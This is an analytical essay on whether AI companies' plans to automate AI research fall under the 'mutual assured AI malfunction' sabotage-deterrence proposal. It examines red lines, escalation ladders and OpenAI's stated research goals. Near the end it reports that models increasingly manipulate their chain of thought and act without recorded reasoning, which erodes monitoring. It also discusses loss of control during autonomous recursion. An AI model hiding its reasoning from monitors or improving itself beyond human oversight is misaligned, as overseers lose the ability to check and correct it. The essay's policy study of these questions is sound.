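# Are AI companies' plans to automate AI research already bids for superintelligence?

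## Deterring superintelligence by the threat of sabotage

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Since 2024, several leading AI companies have said they want AI systems to take over AI research, which could bring superintelligence sooner than human researchers would. In March 2025, the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that if one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that fear of sabotage could keep states from trying. It called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy. The paper is about the conduct of states, but most of the organisations trying to automate AI research are companies, and it is unclear whether the threat of sabotage applies to their plans.

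### The work of AI research

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and China has several. The labs' main product is the model, a very large program that gets its abilities from training. Training is a long computation, run on many thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts the program's internal numbers until it does well on examples and practice tasks. AI research is the search for better and safer models and better ways to train them.

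*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four main activities. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to try first. They design an experiment, which means writing and debugging code and gathering or generating data. They run it, which takes skill at large scale because they must spread the computation over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in during the run. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn as much from half the data with the repetitive examples removed. She writes a filter, trains small models with and without it, and compares their scores. If the filter helps, somebody has to decide whether to use it in a full training run that may cost many millions of dollars.

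Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, separate decisions of that sort from carrying out research and reviewing it. Such decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run, the scaling up of an experiment or the release of a model. They read the public evidence as showing that people at the labs still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). The engineering share is large. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that much of what the labs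 call research is software engineering, which AI models already do well.

In AI-assisted research, AI systems do part of the work, and people choose the questions and judge the results. Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation of AIs, which designs the one after that. Companies more often speak of recursive self-improvement (RSI). An Associated Press report of September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that some labs use the phrase for any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only for the fully autonomous kind. RSI in the broader sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

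Observers disagree about whether AI assistance with research leads to autonomy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on the question in July 2025. Its report describes some observers who take the labs' current use of AI as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The last steps done by people limit the speed of AI research more than their share of the work suggests. Pistillo and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If people keep a fraction *h* of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. The cap is ten times if people keep a tenth of the work, and a hundred times if they keep a hundredth. It disappears only when *h* reaches zero,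 and then other limits take over, such as the supply of computing power for experiments, which Chan and colleagues list among the things that could dampen an acceleration. A lab in a race therefore has a growing incentive to remove people from the process, and a rival state has some reason to see their removal as different in kind from the arrival of better coding tools.

### Why rivals would sabotage a project

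*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the MAIM proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to the labs. Their strategy has three parts. The first, deterrence, is MAIM itself and concerns rival great powers. The second, nonproliferation, concerns terrorists and other rogue actors, who could cause a catastrophe more easily with AI systems that are capable hackers or virologists. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks and Schmidt compared AI chips with uranium and argued that governments should track where the chips go, limit what the most powerful ones will do, and shut down smuggling routes. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen one's own economy and armed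 forces and, for the United States, depending less on Taiwan for chips.

In the Time article, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagine that Beijing has pulled ahead of the American labs and is close to building a superintelligence that can improve itself. China may lose control of the system, which would endanger other countries too. Or it may keep control and gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, whose nuclear deterrents would no longer protect them. American survival is at stake in both cases, so Washington has a reason to threaten the project without first working out which is more likely. Hendrycks and Schmidt expect Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project.

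Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, develop both parts of this argument. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and they think this general speed would matter more than any single weapon. A state whose existence was at stake could not rely on promises of peaceful use. The risk of losing control would be highest during an intelligence recursion, when AIs would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human oversight. Even allies of the state responsible would then have grounds for alarm.

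Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could pull so far ahead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a leap to superintelligence. They disagree about how quickly autonomous research would compound, which nobody has yet observed. If the gain turned out to be modest, there would be much less reason to fear a strategic monopoly. The fear of an AI system outside anyone's control would be less affected, since it does not depend on one state getting far ahead of another.

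Rivals must also be able to carry out the threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can for now. The data centres that train frontier models cost billions of dollars, are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and depend on a fragile supply chain for chips, while security at most labs is lax. Defending all of this would take time and money away from the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that a regime of mutual threats may be the default if sabotage is easy enough, and that fear of a rival's advantage and fear of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could each motivate it.

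MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, a state refrains from a first strike because it expects retaliation, which requires weapons that survive the strike and some certainty about who launched it. Under MAIM, the rival acts before the dangerous system exists. The sabotage is preventive, meaning that it addresses a threat that may arise later, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

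### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder that rises from espionage against a rival's AI projects to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, hostilities that extend beyond AI. They say they are not advocating attacks, but want states to understand the ladder in advance, so that the threat is usually enough and nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state can also use the lower rungs to signal growing discomfort in small steps, which leaves the rival time to change course. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds other conditions for a stable regime, including data centres far from cities and transparency about AI infrastructure.

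One serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may give states little reason to comply. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers sabotage. If the two losses are about equal, a determined state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that raced on would have to spend heavily on protecting its facilities, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also suggest tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, to give rivals a reason to choose safer ones.

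The suggestion about methods is the better answer to Rehman because a state that may keep its data centres, its products and most of its research gives up far less by complying than it would lose through sabotage. The bargain works only if the permitted activity is valuable and both sides can tell it from the forbidden activity.

### Where commercial labs fit

Hendrycks and colleagues would let states keep competing over AI, under the part of their strategy they call competitiveness. They expect deterrence to block the contest for a strategic monopoly, and want states to compete instead on economic growth, military equipment and chip manufacturing. MAIM differs here from the regime in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which uses threats of sabotage to keep AI capabilities low in general.

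A frontier lab that sells models to businesses may use the same chips and engineers to automate AI research. Selling models seems to be competition that MAIM permits, since it earns money, raises productivity and gives the lab's home country an industry that others envy. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. If automating research is ordinary commerce, the threat of sabotage doesn't apply to the labs, but if it is part of the contest for monopoly, the threat applies to some of the most valuable companies in the world. Most of those companies are in the country whose strategy Hendrycks and colleagues were trying to shape.

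The argument that automating AI research belongs to the contest for monopoly has five premises. In this argument, a "superintelligence bid" is a state's attempt to gain unilateral dominance through superintelligence.

1. MAIM deters superintelligence bids.
2. Fully autonomous AI research is a superintelligence bid.
3. The frontier labs aim at fully autonomous AI research.
4. A lab's project counts as the project of its state.
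5. An aim that a lab has announced and funded is already a bid.

If all five premises hold, the labs' current plans are already what MAIM is supposed to deter, even without a further event such as a technical breakthrough or a government takeover. Any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true.

The claim that MAIM deters bids for superintelligence is partly a definition, because deterring bids is the purpose of the threat, and partly a prediction that states will threaten and hold back as described. Rehman and his colleagues contest the prediction.

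Hendrycks and Khoja come close to asserting the premise about autonomous research. They present intelligence recursion as a red line, a threshold that a state says, or lets its rivals infer, would provoke it to act if crossed. They also call intelligence recursion the most likely path to dominance, but that is a weaker claim, since a state might take that path for another reason.

They are blunter about the labs' aims, writing that most frontier companies are "planning for a recursion". Their evidence is a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that a temporary lead could become a durable one, and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI about what would follow if AI did a decade's research in a year. Both remarks are about the effects of such research, and neither is a plan to remove people from it. Ball offers somewhat better support when he calls AI agents that build their own successors a public milestone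 on every frontier lab's roadmap, although people could still be in charge of such agents.

The step from a company's conduct to its home state's responsibility is the least defended part of the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong about automated research. That explains why a rival government would fear a lab, but it does not make the lab's conduct legally attributable to its home state. A government that knew little about a company's research programme would have some reason to object if a rival held it responsible.

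The final premise depends on timing. In the case where Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted, AIs are already engineering the next generation without people. A company that has published a target date and bought the chips has not reached that point. But they also hold that pursuing dominance can count as an act of war, and pursuit begins before success. A rival that waits for proof of autonomous research may be looking for something that happens inside a private company's data centre, over a period that Hendrycks and Khoja put at months to years. Announcements and spending are visible much earlier, but ordinary technology companies also announce and spend to attract customers and investors.

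## What counts as a superintelligence bid

A lab's announcements and spending put it at risk of sabotage only if they match the trigger for that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the trigger in at least five ways, and a project can fit one description but not the others.

### Five descriptions of the trigger

The definition of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". This is the strictest description because it requires a state that wants an advantage over everyone else. A project that fits this description is a superintelligence bid in the strict sense.

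Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to respond when a state pursues a strategic monopoly. The term overlaps with "superintelligence bid", but a monopoly is an outcome, and a state could come close to one without planning it. If American companies pulled far ahead by competing with one another, the United States might become dominant even though nobody in its government had sought that.

The phrase "destabilizing AI project" refers to neither a state nor its motive. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he interprets the phrase as covering projects that could upset the balance of power by creating powerful new capabilities. He points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never define it precisely, though their appendix lists three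 "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A company could build an AI with expert-level virology skills without seeking to dominate anyone, and other states might still call the project destabilizing.

Intelligence recursion is an activity that anyone with enough chips and good enough models could undertake for any reason. The loosest description of a superintelligence bid covers any project that some rival believes poses an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that states will disrupt a superintelligence project whenever a rival perceives it as an imminent threat. If that perception triggers sabotage, a state cannot tell from its own conduct whether it is safe, because that depends on what other governments think.

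Suppose a company with no government contracts automates all of its research because it wants cheaper and better products. It is running an intelligence recursion, but it has not made a bid for dominance in the strict sense, because it is not a state and doesn't want to dominate anyone. Whether the project is destabilising depends on how far ahead the company gets, and whether the risk is unacceptable depends on who is judging.

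*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests another reading, based on what a project aims to build. The paper favours deterrence and cooperation over a race to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In its account of MAIM, nobody builds superintelligence because rivals would probably disrupt any project aimed at it. If the aim is what counts, a company that declared superintelligence to be its purpose would be making a bid however little it had built, while a company that drifted into recursive self-improvement as it improved its coding tools might not be.

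The divergence comes partly from the two fears behind MAIM. The fear of being dominated concerns what a state wants and how far ahead it is, so it fits the strict definition. The fear that somebody will lose control of an AI system applies regardless of motive, as much to a careless company as to an ambitious government.

Another part comes from uncertainty about whether MAIM is a prediction of how states will behave or a recommendation for how they should. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they cannot tell which Hendrycks and colleagues mean, and a commenter who defended the proposal under their post conceded that this could have been clearer. The loosest description makes most sense as a prediction, since frightened governments may well act on fear alone. It would be a poor rule because it would permit sabotage of anything a government claimed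 to find alarming.

### How an intelligence recursion would work

Hendrycks and colleagues count AI research as an intelligence recursion only if it is "fully autonomous", which excludes AI-assisted research. In their illustration, a lab builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human and copies it 10,000 times. They suppose this would speed up AI progress tenfold overall, fitting a decade of progress into a year. The decade before they published, 2015 to 2025, included the invention of the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and every version of ChatGPT up to then.

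Ten thousand copies of an AI, each working 100 times as fast as a person, would do as much work as a million researchers. If the lab had employed a thousand people beforehand, its research labour would have grown a thousandfold for a tenfold gain in the pace of progress, so each tenfold increase in labour would slightly more than double the pace. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore allowing for a great deal of wasted labour. This is reasonable because experiments still need chips and time, and thousands of copies of one AI would tend to have the same ideas. The result depends heavily on that allowance, and a lab already short of chips might gain much less.

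The same figures show why a recursion could matter to a state only slightly behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If the leading country starts a recursion at tenfold speed, it makes five years of progress at the old pace in the six months before its rival reaches the same starting point and begins its own. The rival is still six months behind on the calendar, but the capability gap has grown from six months of progress at the old pace to five years.

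A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post argued that attempting a recursion is a "bid for dominance", while other kinds of AI development might not be. On this view, a state is in danger when the gap between its AI systems and its rival's grows wide, however capable either side is in absolute terms. If both sides could be confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The commenter replied that such theft is arguably itself a form of sabotage, because it closes the gap.

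But the definition of recursion depends on autonomy, and a tenfold speed-up doesn't require full autonomy. By Amdahl's law, if AIs do their part of the work 100 times as fast as people would, the whole process runs ten times as fast even if people still do about nine per cent of the work. Under that definition, the lab would only be doing AI-assisted research, yet it would do ten years' work in one. Rivals afraid of falling behind would have as much reason to worry as they would about true recursion. Those afraid of a loss of control might worry less, because people would still be judging the results, though each person would have far more to judge.

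The word "fully" also gives labs an easy way to stay outside the definition. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a red line that international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested in 2024. Under it, no AI system could improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and help. The paper adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager signs off on each new generation of AIs without understanding how it differs from the last, the process is not fully autonomous in a literal sense, but rivals would have little reason to find the approval reassuring.

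Full autonomy can also be harmless if the scale is small. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that one researcher suggested as a milestone an AI system that trains a model of seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with very little human help. This would show that AIs could do the whole job, but the model would be small by the standards of frontier labs, and the experiment would threaten nobody by itself. Hendrycks had a larger scale in mind when he gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, in a post on X that MIRI quotes.

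### Cases that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as clear

Hendrycks and colleagues object most plainly to a government project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that the United States set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would see such a programme as a push for a superweapon and global control, and would respond before it succeeded with hostile measures that left the United States less secure.

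The commission asked for AGI and did not mention superintelligence, but it defined AGI as a system that would match people in every cognitive domain and outdo the sharpest of them at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It did not say whether AIs or people should do the research. The proposal was a bid because a state would pay for it and its stated purpose was to win a race.

An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), points to Donald Trump's November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research. The order describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It has the language of a bid and the backing of a state, but using AI to speed up science in general falls far short of having AIs design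 their successors.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centres alone if they only serve consumers. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody destroys such a data centre. The distinction is clear in principle, but it depends on what the chips are doing at a given time, and a company could switch many of them from serving customers to running research agents.

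*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that once deterrence has removed the pressure to race, states might together supervise a slow recursion, in which AIs design AIs. They would keep a low tolerance for risk and agree on how to share the benefits. Even if this led to superintelligence, it would not be a bid, because no state would be trying to dominate the rest. A bid also need not involve recursion, since a government could race for superintelligence with human researchers.

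The corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as already under way are much harder to classify. If a Manhattan Project for AI is a bid when a government runs it, the companies would seem to be making bids now. But the phrase may refer only to the size and urgency of the companies' work. The original Manhattan Project was a wartime US Army programme to build a weapon, and a company that raises money from investors and sells subscriptions has little in common with it except scale. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which sense they mean. A commercial lab that automates its research matches none of their clear cases, which are a government in a race, a company that does little more than serve consumers, and a project supervised by a group of states.

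### The dispute over red lines

A vague trigger is a problem for deterrence, because a state can only avoid an act if it knows which act will bring a response. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate clearly where it is.

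Abecassis thinks drawing the line at fully automated AI research would be too late. He says the distance from acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage is extremely short, so a rival that waited for AIs capable of recursion would have almost no time left to respond. He also expects states to approach the line by "salami slicing", taking many small steps, none big enough to justify a reaction. Each generation of models speeds up researchers a little more than the last, so progress towards recursion is smooth.

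Moving the line early enough to be safe would make it cover a great deal of ordinary AI development, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave open to competition. Abecassis argues that AI capabilities advance broadly, so training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people build better tools around it.

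He accepts that drawback. He would instead draw lines at things that are easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, though he acknowledges this would delay some of the benefits of AI. He later helped develop the idea into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while people keep access to current, safe applications. The limits would apply to every lab whatever its aims, so nobody would need to decide whether a given lab was making a bid.

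Wildeford and Delaney made a related objection in April 2025 by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power tolerates its rivals' weapons and responds when they launch. A launch is a single, unmistakable event, and AI development has no equivalent. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

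Wildeford and Delaney mention one nuclear rule that looks more like a line on AI research. For states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, the red line is building a weapon at all. They think this line is also clear and visible, unlike some forms of advanced AI development. They add that governments now see training AI models as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as far beyond acceptable conduct. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating large training runs or data centres as close to acts of war.

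Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM does have a line, which is fully autonomous research by a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state. They rejected the complaint that recursion comes too late, arguing that it would last long enough for rivals to act. If that line proved too close to superintelligence, they added, states could use the inspections and other transparency measures in their proposal to set earlier ones. This concedes much to Abecassis, whose main suggestion was to set the line earlier.

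They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. Courts apply the word "reasonable" without an exact definition, yet it still constrains how people behave. States can combine ambiguous lines with continuing talks about particular developments. If the talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show the other side that it has gone too far.

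The examples support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than they suggest. When a cyberattack blacks out a country, only its severity is in doubt, but a gradual move towards recursion may involve no single event to judge. "Reasonable" works in law because courts hear evidence and settle disputed cases, and no court does that for rival states. Their best answer is the continuing talks, which could settle in advance whether a particular project was acceptable, but only if both governments were willing to discuss their most sensitive technology.

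Hendrycks and Khoja reject some thresholds, such as "AGI", as too vague. They say a state that threatened sabotage over AGI would not shape its rival's expectations, because the threshold is vacuous. Hendrycks told Lawfare that people often take AGI to mean AI that can do the intellectual tasks of a typical person, but that the definition keeps changing. The term "transformative AI" has a different problem, since it often refers to economic impact, which depends partly on how quickly businesses and governments adopt the technology.

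Many companies say they intend to build AGI, but we can learn little from that about whether they are approaching the line that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. An announcement that a company intends to have AIs do its research is much more informative if it gives a date and describes what people will still do.

### What AI researchers think of a red line

AI researchers are also divided. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities, other companies and non-profits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they split over whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, and even those in favour saw problems with applying them. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments, so the participants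 were mostly thinking about regulation rather than sabotage by a foreign state.

One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to capture. If governments drew the line at a particular score on a test of research ability, a harmless model might reach it, or a dangerous process might begin below it. Another participant noted that AI developers have always used software to improve their software, so it is hard to say where self-improvement begins.

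Others doubted that anybody could enforce a line. One researcher at a frontier lab called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also disagreed about when to draw the line, since drawing it too early could block useful work and drawing it too late would do nothing. Another frontier-lab researcher thought that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case an early ban would have done harm for no reason.

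Almost all participants liked transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a lab has automated its research. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer raised the subject. Such reports would also help with MAIM, because rivals could rely less on espionage and guesswork.

Field and colleagues do not claim that their interviews show what the whole field believes. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted were not a random sample. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave. Abecassis had reached one of these, the problem of specification, by a different route.

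### Four tests

The descriptions of the trigger differ along four lines, and each of them gives a question to ask about a project.

1. **The activity.** Is the project fully autonomous AI research, on a scale that could advance the most capable models? If people approve each step without being in a position to refuse, the research is autonomous for this purpose.
2. **The actor.** Is a state responsible for the project, either directly or because a company's conduct counts as the state's own?
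3. **The dominance sought.** Does whoever runs the project want power over rivals that they could not resist, as opposed to profit or a lead in the market?
4. **The act.** Has the project begun, or has somebody only announced it? There are stages in between, such as buying chips, hiring staff and automating parts of the research.

The cases that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as clear give different answers.

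| Case | Fully autonomous research | State responsible | Dominance sought | Under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's Manhattan Project for AGI | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No, only a recommendation |
| A data centre serving consumers | No | Usually not | No | Yes |
| A slow recursion under multilateral supervision | Yes | Several states together | No | No, hypothetical |

Strictly, a bid requires a state that aims for dominance and acts on that aim. The plainest example that Hendrycks and colleagues give, the commission's proposal, was only a plan for a bid when they wrote about it, because no state had acted on it. A bid does not strictly require autonomous research, but Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a recursion in a rival state as grounds for disruption without first establishing who ordered it or why.

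## What OpenAI and Anthropic say they are building

OpenAI has set two dated goals for automating AI research and says it has reached the earlier one. Anthropic has set no date and describes fully autonomous AI research as a possibility that worries it. In their main public statements, neither company commits to removing people from AI research altogether. The argument that the labs are already bidding for superintelligence assumes they aim for this full automation, so it depends on exactly how they describe the systems they want to build.

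### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025). In his blog post *Reflections* (5 January 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was confident the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and that it was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". His reason was that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can achieve alone, and so make the world much richer. He conceded that this sounded like science fiction.

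Altman gave no date for superintelligence, did not explain how OpenAI would get there, and did not mention AI systems doing AI research. A month earlier he had not seemed to expect a sudden jump; Time quoted him as predicting "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. One reading of *Against racing to AGI* implies that declaring superintelligence as a purpose is enough to make a project a bid. By that standard, OpenAI would have been making a bid two months before Hendrycks and colleagues published the MAIM proposal, even though its declaration did not commit it to any particular kind of research.

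On 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, held a livestream about the company's plans. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported that, in a recap on X, Altman said OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he thought the possible effects were large enough that the public should know about it. In *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a viewer's partial transcript of the livestream, one of the speakers describes the dates as internal and adds that "we may be completely wrong about them". Both caveats express doubt about whether OpenAI would succeed, but not about what it was trying to build.

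Altman said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. That scale is far beyond the small, harmless demonstration that one of Field and colleagues' interviewees had in mind.

Asked on the stream when AGI would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He said he would rather build an automated AI researcher and say what that meant than find a definition of AGI to satisfy everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja have much the same complaint about AGI and reject it as a threshold for deterrence. Altman's goal of an automated researcher is much closer to the threshold they prefer.

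Altman and Pachocki only partly defined it that day. Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East paraphrased him as describing a tool that could carry out larger research projects with limited human supervision, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results. He expected the intern to show first that it could complete whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. He also thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away, by which he meant systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions. That is a lower bar than AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

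In an MIT Technology Review interview that The Decoder reported on in March 2026, Pachocki now described the intern as a system that could take over tasks a person would need a few days to do. The 2028 system would consist of many AI agents that work together and tackle hard problems independently in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics. "Of course, you still want people in ..." he said, though he expected the system to come to resemble a whole research lab.

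The list of subjects shows that the name is ambiguous. An "automated AI researcher" can be an AI that does research on any subject or a machine that does research on AI. An AI that works independently on chemistry is part of an intelligence recursion only if someone uses its results to build better AIs.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI clarified what its automated AI researcher would study. It wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the researcher would "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Deep learning is the method behind all current frontier models, and alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI added that the researcher would enable "iterative improvements", meaning that its results would feed into later systems. This account of the research is closer to describing a recursion than anything Pachocki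 was reported as saying in March.

In the same post, OpenAI said it had an automated research intern, on schedule, and was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition matches what Pachocki said in March but is less demanding than what he said in October 2025, because a system could meet it without proposing an experiment.

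OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements, and acknowledged that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This is consistent with its claim of success, since anyone who directs an intern expects to step in, but it shows how modest the first goal was. OpenAI has given no comparably precise definition of the researcher that is supposed to follow.

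### What supervision would mean in 2028

Reports of the October 2025 livestream had suggested a more independent system than the one OpenAI described a year later. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* referred to a "fully autonomous AI researcher" that could run its own projects. Harvey (2025) wrote in eWeek's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the AI would carry out original research from start to finish. The journalists added the word "fully", but ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* quoted Pachocki describing a "system capable of autonomously delivering" on large projects.

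The two accounts are compatible if the system works autonomously within a project and people supervise the choice of projects. Pachocki's remark about people setting the goals suggests this reading. The system would then design, run and analyse experiments, which are three of the four activities into which Chan and colleagues divide AI research, and people would keep most of the fourth, deciding what to work on. Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, expected people to keep less of it. He wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the 2028 system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI had not said that.

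OpenAI said that people now choose what to work on, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By those standards, OpenAI was doing AI-assisted research in September 2026. The company presented this as its current practice and did not say which of these decisions people would still make in 2028.

If they keep all of them, the premise that the labs aim at fully autonomous research is false for OpenAI, at least as it states its aim. If they keep only a formal power of approval, the premise is effectively true. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* found the same ambiguity in the scientists' 2024 red line.

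OpenAI's wording faintly hints that the researcher might choose its own tasks. The intern works under human "direction" and the researcher under human "supervision". Someone who directs work chooses the tasks, whereas a supervisor might only watch and intervene. This is weak evidence, because a company blog post may not be worded precisely and OpenAI has not explained the difference.

Supervision would not much reassure a rival worried only about being left behind, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do a small part of it. Supervision matters more to a rival worried that someone will lose control of an AI system, but the supervisors must be able to tell what the system is doing.

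OpenAI's chief scientist thinks this is getting harder. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day as the September post, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, to check them. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages in training. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any down. He did not think these problems were insurmountable, but he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. To keep an automated researcher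 under human supervision in 2028, OpenAI would need a remedy it did not have in 2026.

### OpenAI and full recursive self-improvement

In the September post, OpenAI also described its work as progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), using the abbreviation without spelling it out. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, noticed this the same day. He thought RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

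Pachocki wrote, "We focus OpenAI research towards RSI," explaining that he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier of AI research. OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at research mathematics by concentrating on it, but has decided not to prioritize this because it considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. That decision is better evidence that the company is pursuing RSI than a slogan would be, because OpenAI is giving up possible progress in mathematics.

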